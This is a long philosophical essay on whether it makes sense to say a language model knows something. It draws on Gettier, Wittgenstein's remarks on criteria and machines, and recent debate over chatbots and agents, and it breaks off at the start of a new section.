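# Does it make sense to ask whether a language model knows something?

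## What it means to ask whether a language model knows something

A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Most people use one through a chatbot. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What is the capital of Australia?" and it replies, "Canberra". The reply is correct, and many people would have guessed Sydney. One person might say the chatbot knows that Canberra is the capital. Another might object that the word "know" applies only to human beings.

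Researchers who study language models mostly talk as if it makes sense to ask whether a model knows something. A common way to measure what a model knows is to give it a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and count it as knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this method to work by Petroni and colleagues in 2019. The standard looks very low, but in ordinary speech we often hold people to one about as low. If someone asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural answer is the number who answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. The example comes from *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which adds that some philosophers accept this as a lightweight sense of "know" while others consider it loose talk. Either way, the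 objecting bystander needs to explain how the student's "Vienna" differs from the chatbot's "Canberra".

### False, senseless or idle

The bystander could mean that "the chatbot knows" is false, that it is meaningless, or that asking about it is pointless. These complaints need quite different arguments, but people switch between them, sometimes within a paragraph.

To show that the sentence is false, the bystander has to name something that knowing requires and show that the chatbot lacks it. Part of that work is empirical, and a change to the system could change the verdict. Anyone who calls "the chatbot knows" false also grants that the sentence makes sense, and so that there is some way things would be if it were true. "Sydney is the capital of Australia", for example, can be false only because it makes a definite claim about Sydney.

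Calling a sentence senseless is a stronger charge than calling it false. Philosophers call a sentence a category mistake when it applies a word to the wrong kind of thing, as in "The number two is blue". According to *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such sentences are odd in a different way from plain falsehoods like "2 + 2 = 5", and one symptom is that negating them does not remove the oddness. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is true and useful, but "The number two isn't blue" is about as odd as the sentence it denies. This gives a rough test of what the bystander means. If they would happily say "The chatbot does not know that Canberra is the capital", as one might of a toddler, they think the original sentence is false. If the denial seems equally out of place to them, they think the original is senseless. Their argument must then rest on how the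 word "know" gets its meaning, and examining the machine more closely would be irrelevant.

The line between the two is less clear than this suggests. Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", held that these sentences are meaningless, and by the 1950s most philosophers agreed. Quine did not, and dismissed the view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". The view also has trouble with reports of dreams and opinions. "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" is a meaningful report, which is hard to explain if the words after "that" mean nothing. Similarly, "Alice thinks the chatbot knows the capital of Australia" reports a recognisable opinion. A defender of the view can reply that the whole report has a meaning even though one part of it lacks one, so the point is not decisive. Still, few speakers hear "the chatbot knows the capital" as odd in the way that blue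 numbers are odd, so anyone who thinks it senseless needs an argument beyond how it sounds.

Both complaints appear within a few lines of each other in Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), a widely discussed warning against using words like "know" and "believe" loosely. Shanahan imagines a simple question-answering system that correctly tells a user that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He allows that one might say the network inside it "knows" which words tend to follow which, but calls it a "profound category mistake" to confuse this with knowing where Burundi is. He writes that the idea of the whole system having beliefs makes sense and involves no category error, but that for a system this simple the answer is "surely still 'no'". The two passages are consistent because the first is about the network and the second is about the whole system. But a reader who remembers only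 the phrase "category mistake" may think Shanahan dismisses the question about the system as nonsense, when he actually thinks the claim is false.

A survey that Fierro and colleagues ran, with 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers, suggests that many sceptics are in a similar position. Asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no. Asked whether they could in theory, 33% said no. So at least a fifth of the philosophers said no to the claim about present models without ruling out the possibility. That fits people who think the claim false of the models of 2024 better than people who think it senseless. (The sample is small, and the models have changed a good deal since.)

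A question can make sense and have a true answer but still be idle. Whether Napoleon had an even number of hairs on his head at Waterloo makes sense and presumably has a true answer, but it isn't worth investigating. The case for calling the Canberra question idle too is that everything worth finding out about the chatbot can be put in other words. We can ask how often it is right about capitals, whether it gives the same answer when the user rephrases the question, and whether it sticks to Canberra when the user insists on Sydney. Once we have those answers, asking whether it knows seems to leave nothing further to find out. This argument works equally well whether or not the chatbot knows, so evidence about its inner workings doesn't affect it. A decision that depended on whether the word "knows" applies would count against it. But a teacher could ask the same replacement questions about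 a student, and hardly anyone concludes that asking what students know is idle. Someone who thinks the question is idle for chatbots needs to say what makes students different.

### Bare model, chatbot and agent

"Language model" is a name for several things, and a claim that holds for one of them may fail for another.

The *bare model* is the trained network alone. It takes in text and only gives a probability for each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of Australia is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Canberra". A separate program has to produce sentences by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the text and running the network again.

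A *chatbot* is a system built on such a network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how developers make one. They first train the network to predict text from a huge collection of websites, books and code, after which it is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. They then train it on example prompts with suitable responses, and after that on people's rankings of its answers, which favour helpful and honest ones. Software around the network manages the turns of the conversation. In the simple system that Shanahan describes, this software also adds a hidden preface to the user's question, so that the text reads like the transcript of a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant and the most likely continuation is an answer.

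An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the results and adjusts. If an agent with a search tool first answered that Australia's capital is Sydney, it could check a government website and correct itself.

Shanahan's main argument is that the bare model has no access to any reality against which to measure its words, and no other way of applying a standard of truth to them, such as agreement with other speakers. It stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and nobody thinks an encyclopedia literally knows where Burundi is. This argument has considerable force against the network alone, but less against a system that regularly consults outside sources and updates itself accordingly. Shanahan grants that talk of belief becomes "more compelling" for such a system, though he stays wary of it. His example was a simple system from 2022. Many chatbots now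 search the web while answering, which makes them agents in a small way, so his verdict does not automatically apply to them.

The fact that developers trained a network to predict text does not show that it only predicts text and so knows nothing. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". Later training optimises the network for other things, and the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Researchers have to study the trained network to find out what goes on inside it when it produces "Canberra". Shanahan does not depend on this inference. He considers the reply that training might give rise to richer mechanisms, and answers that these would still leave the network without access to the world. Rejecting the inference does not, however, show that the model knows anything.

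### What knowing requires

The kind of knowledge at stake is *propositional knowledge*, knowing that something is so. The usual starting point, which *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out, is an analysis into three conditions. Someone knows a given thing exactly when:

- the thing is true (the truth condition);
- the person believes it (the belief condition);
- the person has justification for that belief (the justification condition).

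The truth condition is the easy one to check. The chatbot meets this condition because Canberra is the capital. If it had answered "Sydney", it would have failed, however confident the wording.

The belief condition requires something close to being sure, or to a commitment, rather than just thinking something fairly likely. Much of the disagreement over chatbots starts here, because it is unclear whether anything in a chatbot counts as belief. But not all philosophers accept the condition, even for people. In 1966, Colin Radford described a man who takes a history quiz convinced that he is guessing, yet correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died and answers most of the other questions correctly too. Radford concluded that the man knows the date, because he learned it once and never forgot it, although he does not believe it. If Radford is right, proving that chatbots have no beliefs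 would not settle whether they have knowledge. Others reply that the man does believe it without realising, or that he does not really know it.

Justification is whatever separates knowledge from a lucky guess. Someone who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it will, even if it does. Philosophers have long disagreed about what justification consists of. Internalists look for it within the subject, for instance in evidence the subject can bring to mind. Externalists allow other factors to count, such as whether the belief came from a process that tends to produce true ones. In a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, reported in Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 50.5% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards externalism and 35.7% internalism. The choice makes a large difference to the Canberra case. If a reliable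 process is enough, a chatbot that almost always gets capitals right has a decent claim to justification, supposing it has beliefs at all. If justification has to rest on experiences open to introspection, the chatbot can have it only if it has experiences, which raises the question of whether it is conscious.

Meeting all three conditions is not enough for knowledge. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) imagines that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he does not realise it. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has strong evidence for it. But he does not know it, because it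 is true of him and the coins in his own pocket, while his evidence is about Jones.

The structure of Smith's case isn't specific to human beings. Suppose an agent's search tool nearly always returns reliable sources, but this time it returns a hoax page that assigns cities to countries at random and happens to pair Australia with Canberra. Whether or not agents have beliefs, this is the same kind of luck as Smith's.

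Philosophers have spent decades looking for a further condition that would rule out such cases. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that the usual approach cannot succeed. Her method produces a counterexample to any added condition that a false belief could meet. It starts with a justified false belief that meets the condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. Timothy Williamson draws the more radical conclusion that knowledge is too basic to break down into belief and other parts.

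People also speak of knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle or make a pie. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that this is different from knowing facts, and *Knowledge How*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his view as the received one. If Ryle is right, the objecting bystander could say that the chatbot knows how to answer questions about capitals but does not know that Canberra is one. But if knowing how to do something amounts to knowing certain facts, as his opponents think, then anyone who grants that the chatbot has this skill must also grant that it knows some facts, though perhaps not this one.

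### The missing definition

Sixty years after Gettier, no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance. *Gettier Problems*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds no consensus that any attempted repair works. Philosophers also disagree about whether the standard for knowing stays fixed. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 54.6% leaned towards the view that it shifts with the context in which someone uses the word "know", and 25.5% towards the view that it does not.

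Teachers find out what their students know even though nobody has an agreed definition of human knowledge. The common objection that talk of machine knowledge is empty without a definition therefore fails. A better objection is that we lack agreed examples of machine knowledge. Philosophers test definitions of human knowledge against many examples on which nearly everyone agrees, and Gettier's paper succeeded because readers shared his verdict on Smith. With language models, there is no such agreement even about whether they know anything. When Fierro and colleagues asked whether models know things now, 11% of the philosophers said yes, and the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. We would therefore have little to test a definition of machine knowledge against, unless human cases can serve as the test for machines as well.

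### Six answers

Philosophers and computer scientists have answered the Canberra question in roughly six ways. Some, drawing on Wittgenstein, hold that "know" has its meaning only within human life, so it makes no sense to apply it to a chatbot. Others hold that only agents who can answer for what they say can know things, and that a chatbot doesn't know because it can't do this. A third group thinks the word applies by degrees, and applies better as systems become more like human beings. A fourth thinks the ordinary word already covers animals and language models, so the chatbot does know that Canberra is the capital. A fifth thinks the facts about the chatbot are not in dispute, and that we only have to choose how to use the word. A sixth wants a definition suited to machines. For example, Yildirim and Paul propose "instrumental knowledge" in *From task structures to world models* (2023),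 and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) adapts the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies.

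## The argument that mental words make sense only within human life

If the first of these six answers is right, there is nothing for most of the others to be right about. People who give it usually draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge, and above all on his *Philosophical Investigations*, a book of short numbered remarks that came out in 1953, two years after his death. Wittgenstein never set the argument out in steps, and he might well have rejected part of it. Reduced to premises, it runs roughly as follows:

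1. The meaning of a word lies in how people use it, and that includes the criteria for applying it.
2. The criteria for "knows" come from what people do and say in a life they share.
3. A language model neither meets these criteria nor fails them.
4. So "the model knows that Canberra is the capital" has no sense.

"Criterion" has a special meaning here, which remark 354 illustrates by contrasting the criteria for rain with its symptoms. A falling barometer is a symptom, because we learn from experience that rain tends to follow it. The look and feel of falling water are criteria, because the meaning of the word "rain" connects them to rain. Criteria can still mislead, since a garden sprinkler outside the window may look just like rain, but anyone who understands the word can see why the sprinkler looks like rain and not like something else. For "knows", the criteria would include giving the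 right answer, being able to say why it is right, acting on it, and correcting people who get it wrong.

The second premise rests on Wittgenstein's idea of a *form of life*, the shared activities and reactions within which words have their use. He wrote in remark 241 that human beings agree in the language they use, and that this is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life". A child learns the word "know" by being asked questions, giving directions, making excuses ("I didn't know it was yours") and catching other people in mistakes or lies. According to the argument, the word would have no use without such activities.

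The natural reply is that we do understand the sentence, because it means that the chatbot is in the same state as a person who knows. Wittgenstein answers this kind of reply in remark 350, where he imagines someone explaining "It is 5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is 5 o'clock here. This doesn't explain the sentence, because nobody has said what would count as its being the same time in both places. Similarly, "the same state as a person who knows" explains nothing until someone says what would count as a chatbot's being in that state. This objection seems to deserve a proper answer even if the rest of the argument fails.

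### What Wittgenstein wrote about machines

The harshest passage is in the Blue Book, notes that Wittgenstein dictated to his students in 1933 and 1934. There he compares asking whether a machine can think with asking whether the number 3 has a colour. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, takes this to mean that Wittgenstein then thought it a category mistake to attribute thinking to machines. Wittgenstein explains that the trouble is not the lack of a suitable machine, as it was when no machine could yet liquefy a gas.

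His wording is more cautious than the comparison, though, since he writes that "a machine thinks" *seems* somehow nonsensical. He traces this impression to the view that personal experience is the basis of everything we say about physical processes and so can't be a product of them. A few lines later he treats this view as a source of confusion. The passage therefore at least partly describes how the question strikes someone who is already confused, and is a poor one to cite for the claim that machines cannot think.

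By the time of the *Investigations* the tone is different. Remark 359 asks whether a machine could think, or be in pain, and replies with another question: is the human body to count as such a machine? It "surely comes as close as possible" to being one. In remark 360 someone protests that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein asks whether that is an empirical statement and answers that it isn't. We only say that something thinks, he continues, if it is a human being or "what is like one". He then adds that we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits too. (The 2009 translation has "perhaps even of ghosts".)

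Remark 281 applies the same condition to sensation, sight, hearing and consciousness. One can say that something has or lacks these only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like) a living human being". Remark 283 makes the same point about pain.

Because all these remarks contain a clause about resemblance, they state a condition that a machine might meet, rather than confining mental words to human beings. The resemblance does not always have to be close. In remark 284, Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations, which seems as hopeless as ascribing them to a number. Then he asks the reader to look at a wriggling fly, and at once pain "seems able to get a foothold". A fly is not much like a person, but its wriggling is apparently enough for it to make sense to ascribe pain to it.

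In remark 282, Wittgenstein describes talk of a doll's pain as a secondary use of the word. This suggests that children can play at comforting a doll only because they already know what it is to comfort a person, so the doll example may not mean that he was relaxed about who or what can think. A sceptic could say that talk of a chatbot's knowledge also has only a borrowed meaning, as in a game. One difference is that people act on what chatbots tell them, for example when they book flights, whereas nobody acts on a doll's pain outside the game.

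In the same remark, Wittgenstein considers the objection that a pot can see and hear in a fairy tale, and that the tale is merely untrue, not nonsense. He replies that it is not so simple, and asks whether we have a clear picture of the circumstances in which we would say that a pot talked. People say every day that chatbots know things, so we do have a clear picture of the circumstances in which they say it. It remains open whether what they say could be true.

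### Brains and networks

The best-known recent use of these remarks concerns brains. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (Bennett and Hacker 2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, a leading interpreter of Wittgenstein, object to scientists who write that the brain thinks or decides. They argue that such claims are "devoid of sense" rather than false. In their view, only the person or animal as a whole can be said to see, think or decide. They call ascribing these abilities to a part of the creature the *mereological fallacy*, after the branch of logic that deals with parts and wholes. Similarly, a car needs its engine to overtake a lorry, but the engine itself can't overtake one.

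If this is right, it counts against saying that a bare model knows something. The trained network is to the chatbot roughly what a brain is to a person, so saying "the network knows that Canberra is the capital" repeats the neuroscientists' mistake. Saying "the middle layers of the network know it" makes the mistake twice, because the layers are only part of the network, which is itself only part of the chatbot. Shanahan's distinction between the network and the whole system counts against such claims in a similar way.

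But the argument moves the predicate from the part to the whole, so it needs a whole to which the predicate can properly apply. For a brain, the whole is a person, and everyone agrees that people think. For a chatbot, the whole is the network and the software that runs the conversation, and whether that system can know anything is the original question. Bennett and Hacker would have to go back to remark 281 to settle it. One review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* leaves out the remark's clause about resemblance and quotes it as if it concerned only human beings. The mereological fallacy is therefore a reason to ask about systems rather than networks, but it gives us no reason to expect a particular answer.

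The comparison with a brain is also inexact. A brain is part of one person for life, but a single trained network can serve thousands of unconnected conversations at once, under several product names, so it is not obvious how many wholes the network is part of.

Not everyone agrees that applying mental words to brains is a fallacy. Daniel Dennett, as Balderas Rosas (2014) describes in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, thinks it legitimate to explain a person's abilities by attributing simpler and simpler psychological capacities to parts of the brain. *Do Brains Think?*, a critical study of Bennett and Hacker, defends them against John Searle's charge that they are behaviourists, but finds a stronger objection in Quine's naturalism, which denies any strict division between psychological and neurological categories. Quine also doubted that there is a sharp line between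 questions of meaning and questions of fact. Without such a line, it is hard to tell whether a claim is "devoid of sense" or "wildly at odds with everything we believe", and new facts can change what we believe.

### Does a word need criteria?

The classic attack on the first premise is *Operationalism and ordinary language* (Chihara and Fodor 1965). It argues that Wittgenstein's later philosophy of mind rests on a form of *operationalism*, the view that a term's meaning lies in the procedures for telling whether it applies. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argue that this leads to a "logical behaviorism" on which the link between a mental state and the behaviour that shows it is part of the meaning of the word for that state. They reject this theory and propose instead that we attribute mental states to people because those states explain their behaviour, and that we are entitled to do so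 when the explanation as a whole is a good one.

An example from astronomy shows how this can work without criteria. In 1846 astronomers inferred that Neptune existed because it explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The irregularities were not a criterion for the planet, since they are not part of the meaning of "planet". Nor were they a symptom that astronomers had learned by first observing Neptune and the irregularities together, because nobody had yet recognised Neptune as a planet. If "she knows the way" works like this, we can ask of anything whether knowledge belongs in the best explanation of what it does. The question would then make sense for a given chatbot even if the answer is no.

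The strength of Chihara and Fodor's objection depends on how strictly one takes "criteria". The objection is strong if the meaning of a word includes a fixed list of grounds for applying it, and the word has no sense where none of those grounds apply. People have gone on using many scientific words sensibly after the original grounds for applying them changed. But Wittgenstein often writes as if criteria were looser than a fixed list. Discussing reading, he remarks that we use the word for "a family of cases" and apply different criteria in different circumstances (remark 164).

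The looser idea is hard to object to. Someone with no notion of what counts for or against a person's knowing the way would not understand "She knows the way". But the looser idea doesn't establish the argument's conclusion, because criteria that already vary with the circumstances among human beings may vary a little further and apply to something new. Getting from "the criteria come from human life" to "the word has no sense outside it" requires the strict version, which Chihara and Fodor give us good reason to doubt.

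### Where a word comes from and how far it reaches

Even if the word "know" developed within human life, that doesn't show that it applies only there. "Computer" was once the name of a job, held by people who did calculations, often in large teams. When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he modelled his imaginary machines on a person calculating by rule. Wittgenstein commented, "These machines are humans who calculate." Lupacchini (2026) takes this comment to capture the core of Turing's case for his definition. Today "computer" refers to a machine, and hardly anyone hears the word as a metaphor.

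Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that "computer" came to apply to machines by acquiring a new use, with its own standards. This shows that "know" could acquire a sense for chatbots, not that it has one now. Some defenders would resist even the milder claim that machines calculate. Hacker's *Men, minds and machines* (1990) still puts "calculate" in quotation marks when the subject is computers. That position looks hard to defend. A machine and a clerk who multiply the same two numbers should get the same result, and we check both for errors in the same way. If "calculates" has a different sense in the two cases, it is hard to say what the difference is.

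Teams that operate rovers on Mars tell the time there by the position of the sun in the Martian sky. Clock time on Earth depends on the sun's position too, so "5 o'clock on Mars" has a use. "5 o'clock on the sun" still has none, because on the sun there is no such position to go by. Likewise, to decide whether "know" makes sense for a chatbot, we should ask which of the things that give the word a use among people are also present with the chatbot. The word's origin in human life is not enough to answer that.

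Suppose a creature from another planet lands in a desert, picks up some English and asks where it can find water. Someone points it to a well behind a hill, and it walks there and drinks. The next day it takes a thirsty companion to the well, and when the companion goes the wrong way, it calls the companion back. The creature has no human ancestors or upbringing, but it would still be very odd to say that "it knows where the well is" makes no sense.

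In remark 206, Wittgenstein considers a human version of the case. An explorer arrives in a country with an entirely strange language, and Wittgenstein asks when we would say that the people there give orders, understand them and obey them. He answers that the common behaviour of mankind is our "system of reference" for interpreting an unknown language. His followers can say that the visitor at the well shares enough of this behaviour, since it gets thirsty, looks for things and acts on what it hears. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the second premise, which now requires some sort of life in which words and actions are connected, rather than a place in human life.

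Chatbots may well not meet the revised requirement. In remark 207, Wittgenstein describes people who go about ordinary human activities while making sounds that seem to be speech but have no regular connection with what they do. He concludes that there is too little regularity to call it language. One could say that a simple chatbot's words connect only with other words. An agent is different because what it writes regularly leads to a search, a purchase or a change in a file, and the outcome affects what it writes next.

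Suppose instead that the visitor never lands and we have only its radio messages, in text. It answers our questions, and one day it tells us that a certain star will dim in March, which it does. People would certainly ask whether the sender had known this would happen or had guessed, and they would understand the question before they had any idea what the sender was. If it turned out to be an unattended machine, some would conclude that it hadn't known, so the earlier claim that it had was false. Others might feel that the question no longer applied, because there was nobody there to know or not know. Intuition doesn't make clear which of them is right. But the question made sense when people asked it, and they had only text to go on.

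### How like a human being?

The third premise applies the argument to actual machines. Gerard Casey examined an argument of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Wittgenstein* (Casey 1988). In his reconstruction, as Penco reports it, we are entitled to say that something thinks only if it is a human being or sufficiently like one, and machines are not sufficiently like human beings, so we cannot say that machines think.

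Casey objects that the second step is too weak to support the conclusion. Ruling out thinking machines for good would require showing that machines can *never* be sufficiently like human beings, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that in advance. Without the "never", the step is a claim about existing machines, which evidence can count for or against. The phrase "sufficiently like" is also vague. A chatbot's writing closely resembles a human being's, but a chatbot doesn't eat, and the argument doesn't specify which similarities matter.

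A weaker version of the argument is still coherent. The sense of a word may depend on facts, as Wittgenstein thought it often does. In remark 142 he observes that pricing cheese by weight would lose its point if lumps of cheese frequently grew or shrank for no reason. Similarly, someone might concede that future machines could be like us and still insist that, as things stand, "the chatbot knows" has no point. This position is much more modest than the original one, since the next product release could make it false, and whoever holds it has to say which facts are missing.

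The same remark contains a different suggestion, which may be closer to the truth about chatbots. Wittgenstein writes that we can be sure how to use a word only in normal cases, and that our doubts grow as the cases get stranger. In a doubtful case, our ordinary use of the word supports conflicting answers or gives no firm guidance. Asking for the colour of a number is very different, because our ordinary use of colour words gives no support to any answer.

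The claim that a model neither meets nor fails the criteria has a further problem. Criteria come in contrasting sets. In remark 269, Wittgenstein distinguishes behaviour that shows someone doesn't understand a word, behaviour that shows he only thinks he does, and behaviour that shows he understands it correctly. A stone shows none of these, which is why it is silly to call a stone ignorant. But suppose we ask two chatbots for the capital of Australia. One answers "Canberra" however we phrase the question, and the other answers "Sydney" and adds that the parliament overlooks the harbour. We can easily tell them apart, using the same contrast we use with students. If the second chatbot fails the test, then it is false that it knows the capital, and the third premise is wrong about it.

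A defender might answer that resemblance in one test shows little. Beran (2014), in *Wittgensteinian Perspectives on the Turing Test*, develops this thought with the example of a parrot. We say that parrots speak, but not that a talented one tells stories, because a storyteller can also sum up the plot so far, resume after an interruption and go over one episode in more detail. It makes no sense to ask any of this of a parrot. On this approach, whether a machine thinks depends on what else has to make sense if we say that it does. Wittgenstein himself remarks that we don't say of a parrot or a gramophone that it talks to itself (remark 344).

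This is a better test than overall likeness to a human being, and chatbots do surprisingly well on it. They can sum up the plot, resume the story and expand an episode on request, all of which the parrot can't do. The words that accompany "know" would include "learn", "find out", "forget", "be sure" and "be wrong". An agent that first answers "Sydney" and then checks a government website has found out that it was wrong, and it is hard to describe what happened more naturally. Other words apply less clearly, since "forgot" fits less comfortably and "was sure" is contestable. Beran concluded that calling a successful chatbot a thinking thing without qualification is problematic, but not necessarily incorrect once and for all. He wrote in 2014, and the parrot comparison seems much less apt for the chatbots built since then.

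### Pain and knowledge

"Think", "know" and "feel pain" should be treated separately, though this section has so far grouped them together. Wittgenstein's remark 281 lists sensations, seeing, hearing and consciousness, and remark 283 is about pain. Knowing is not among these, and his remarks about it have a different character.

The argument from criteria is strongest for pain. Wittgenstein starts with how people naturally express it. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults then teach him words that take the place of crying (remark 244). Where there is nothing like crying or flinching, the word lacks the behaviour it grew out of. A chatbot that writes "I am in pain" has no injury to cry about, and it would have written the same sentence just as readily in a story.

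Knowing is closer to an ability than to an experience such as pain. Wittgenstein writes in remark 150 that the grammar of "knows", meaning the rules for using the word sensibly, is closely related to that of "can" and "is able to", and also to that of "understands". He compares these words with how we talk about pain. We can say that someone has been in continuous pain since yesterday, and that he has understood a word since yesterday, but it is odd to say that he has understood it continuously. It is also normal to ask when someone's pains got less, but peculiar to ask when he stopped understanding the word. Similarly, it is odd to ask whether someone knows how to play chess all the time or only while making a move. We can therefore say that someone knows something without having to find an experience that lasts as long as the knowledge does.

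If knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia is largely a matter of being able to give the answer, use it and correct others, then the relevant resemblance to humans is in what a thing can do. A chatbot resembles humans a good deal in this respect, and it doesn't need a face or a body that flinches.

One reason for caution is that Wittgenstein's examples, which are the alphabet, chess and continuing a series of numbers, look more like knowing how than knowing that. The gap is smaller than it appears, since he also mentions the multiplication table, and knowing the table includes knowing that seven eights are fifty-six. A second reason is that he links knowing to understanding as well as to ability, and he thinks that the circumstances, not merely the right words, entitle us to say "now he understands" (remarks 154 and 155). A critic can fairly ask whether a chatbot's circumstances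 are of the right kind. Someone who thinks that justification requires experiences open to introspection will have a separate objection, which does not come from Wittgenstein.

The passage that bears most directly on machines is about reading. Wittgenstein first sets aside understanding, so that "reading" means only turning written marks into the right sounds. He then imagines "human beings or creatures of some other kind" that we train as reading-machines (remark 157). Early in the training, one pupil happens to make roughly the right sound. A bystander says he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil goes on getting words right, and after a while the teacher says that now he can read. Wittgenstein says that, for the living pupil, it makes no sense to ask which word he read first unless we lay down a definition, such as the first of fifty correct words in a row. The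 change was in the pupil's behaviour over a stretch of time.

He then turns to a real machine that translates marks into sounds, perhaps as a player piano does. He writes that we *could* say this machine began to read only after certain parts had been connected by wires, and so could identify the first word it read. He shows no sign of thinking that "the machine read" is nonsense like "the number 3 is blue".

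Most of this fits a language model. A single correct "Canberra" may be an accident, unlike a long run of correct answers to varied questions. The network changes gradually during training, so there is probably no first capital city that we could say it got right by knowing the answer. Researchers can also look inside the network for something that corresponds to the wires, although it is a separate question whether what they find should count. But the passage can't show that knowing is as easy to separate from understanding as reading is. Wittgenstein stipulated that reading would not include understanding, and nobody is entitled to stipulate the same for "know". The passage does show that a word for a human accomplishment can apply to a machine when the word picks out an ability, and that Wittgenstein saw nothing improper in this.

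### How Wittgenstein's readers divide

Penco sorts interpreters into antagonists, who use Wittgenstein against artificial intelligence, and compatibilists, who find him congenial to it. Hubert Dreyfus, an antagonist, argued from the 1970s onwards that nobody can program a form of life. Stuart Shanker stresses that calculation is subject to norms, and distinguishes following a rule mechanically from following a mechanical rule. The antagonists' view has long been dominant. According to *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* (2025), readers who deny that Wittgenstein was a behaviourist in any damaging sense typically take him to be hostile to artificial intelligence. Gardavski's *Wittgenstein and LaMDA* (2022) extends the hostile reading to Google's language model LaMDA, and uses Wittgenstein's account of meaning to resist likening its work to a human being's.

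Penco is a compatibilist, though he warns against likening artificial intelligence to human intelligence too quickly. He points to Wittgenstein's attack on the idea that thinking is a hidden process running alongside speech, and to his description of thinking as "operating with signs". If our own words don't need a hidden process alongside them to count as thought, then the lack of one is no objection to saying that a machine thinks. Penco also mentions a remark, already used by an earlier compatibilist, about a possible game that now brings chatbots to mind. In the game, I produce information automatically, and other people treat it just as they treat information that I haven't produced automatically.

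Sunday Grève (2023) takes the boldest compatibilist position, arguing in *Artificial Forms of Life* that machines can come to share the human form of life and, with it, a human kind of mind. He opposes Dreyfus and the philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs. Fuchs holds that understanding requires a shared form of life, and that machines are excluded in principle because they have no living body. Sunday Grève replies that Wittgenstein never drew this conclusion. He holds that something can resemble a living human being without being human or alive, and he reads remark 284 as rejecting the idea that life is required in addition to lifelike behaviour. A skilfully worked string puppet also behaves in a lifelike way, so he adds that the behaviour must belong to a form of life, which he takes to be "objectively nothing but a pattern of activity".

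This reading makes it easier for machines to qualify than one might expect. Sunday Grève treats the language-games Wittgenstein lists in remark 23 as small-scale forms of life. They include making up a story, guessing riddles, solving a problem in applied arithmetic and translating from one language into another. Chatbots do all of these with people daily, and people rely on the results. The list also includes praying and cursing, where the case for chatbots is less convincing. However, Sunday Grève insists that human capacities are very specific, so that a dog's fear resembles human fear without being a lesser amount of the same thing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that joins in a few of our activities might have something that resembles our knowledge but differs from it, and there might be a case for calling it "knowledge". His main claim is about what machines could become, and it doesn't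 by itself imply that today's chatbots have human minds.

Recent work on language models, some of which Beran (2026) surveys in *Alone Together*, has not closed the gap. Reto Gubelmann (2023) thinks that language models still fall short of understanding language but could in principle understand it, because mastery of a language consists in use. Abdel-Rahman (2024) uses Wittgenstein to argue against critics of artificial intelligence, and accuses Noam Chomsky and Robert Brandom of an unjustifiably human-centred picture of intelligence. Williams (2025), by contrast, draws on Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude towards another person is "an attitude towards a soul", meaning a way of responding to someone that comes before any opinion about what is going on inside them. Williams, who writes about people grieving for chatbots, argues that relating to a chatbot as a person is a derivative,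 "parasitic" case of this attitude. One can accept this claim about treating something as a person without deciding whether a chatbot knows facts about geography.

Beran spent a long time asking ChatGPT for songs with a mood he calls "melancholic euphoria". The suggestions were mostly hopeless. He admits that the request was unfair and that his friends might have done no better. But with friends, he says, the fumbling is part of the fun, because they trust one another to be trying to make sense. With the chatbot he felt alone with his private phrase. He says explicitly that he is describing our present concepts and attitudes, not what chatbots are or will be able to do.

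Beran's article also describes a conversation that went well, in which ChatGPT gave him and his daughter a short, satisfying answer about what octopuses use their suckers for. ChatGPT failed when he wanted a companion in an experience but succeeded when he wanted facts, as one would expect if "know" applies to chatbots more readily than "feel" does. Beran still finds all such conversations lacking, however useful they are, because people and chatbots do not yet hold each other accountable for what they say.

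## The view that only agents who answer for what they say can know

Some philosophers argue that knowing anything requires the accountability that Beran found missing in chatbots. Others also conclude that chatbots know nothing, but because they are tools and tools can't know things. Both groups could accept that the word "know" makes sense outside human life and still deny that a chatbot knows Canberra is the capital of Australia. People often cite the two arguments together, but they rest on different premises and lead to opposite conclusions about whether horses can know things.

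### Maps and abacuses

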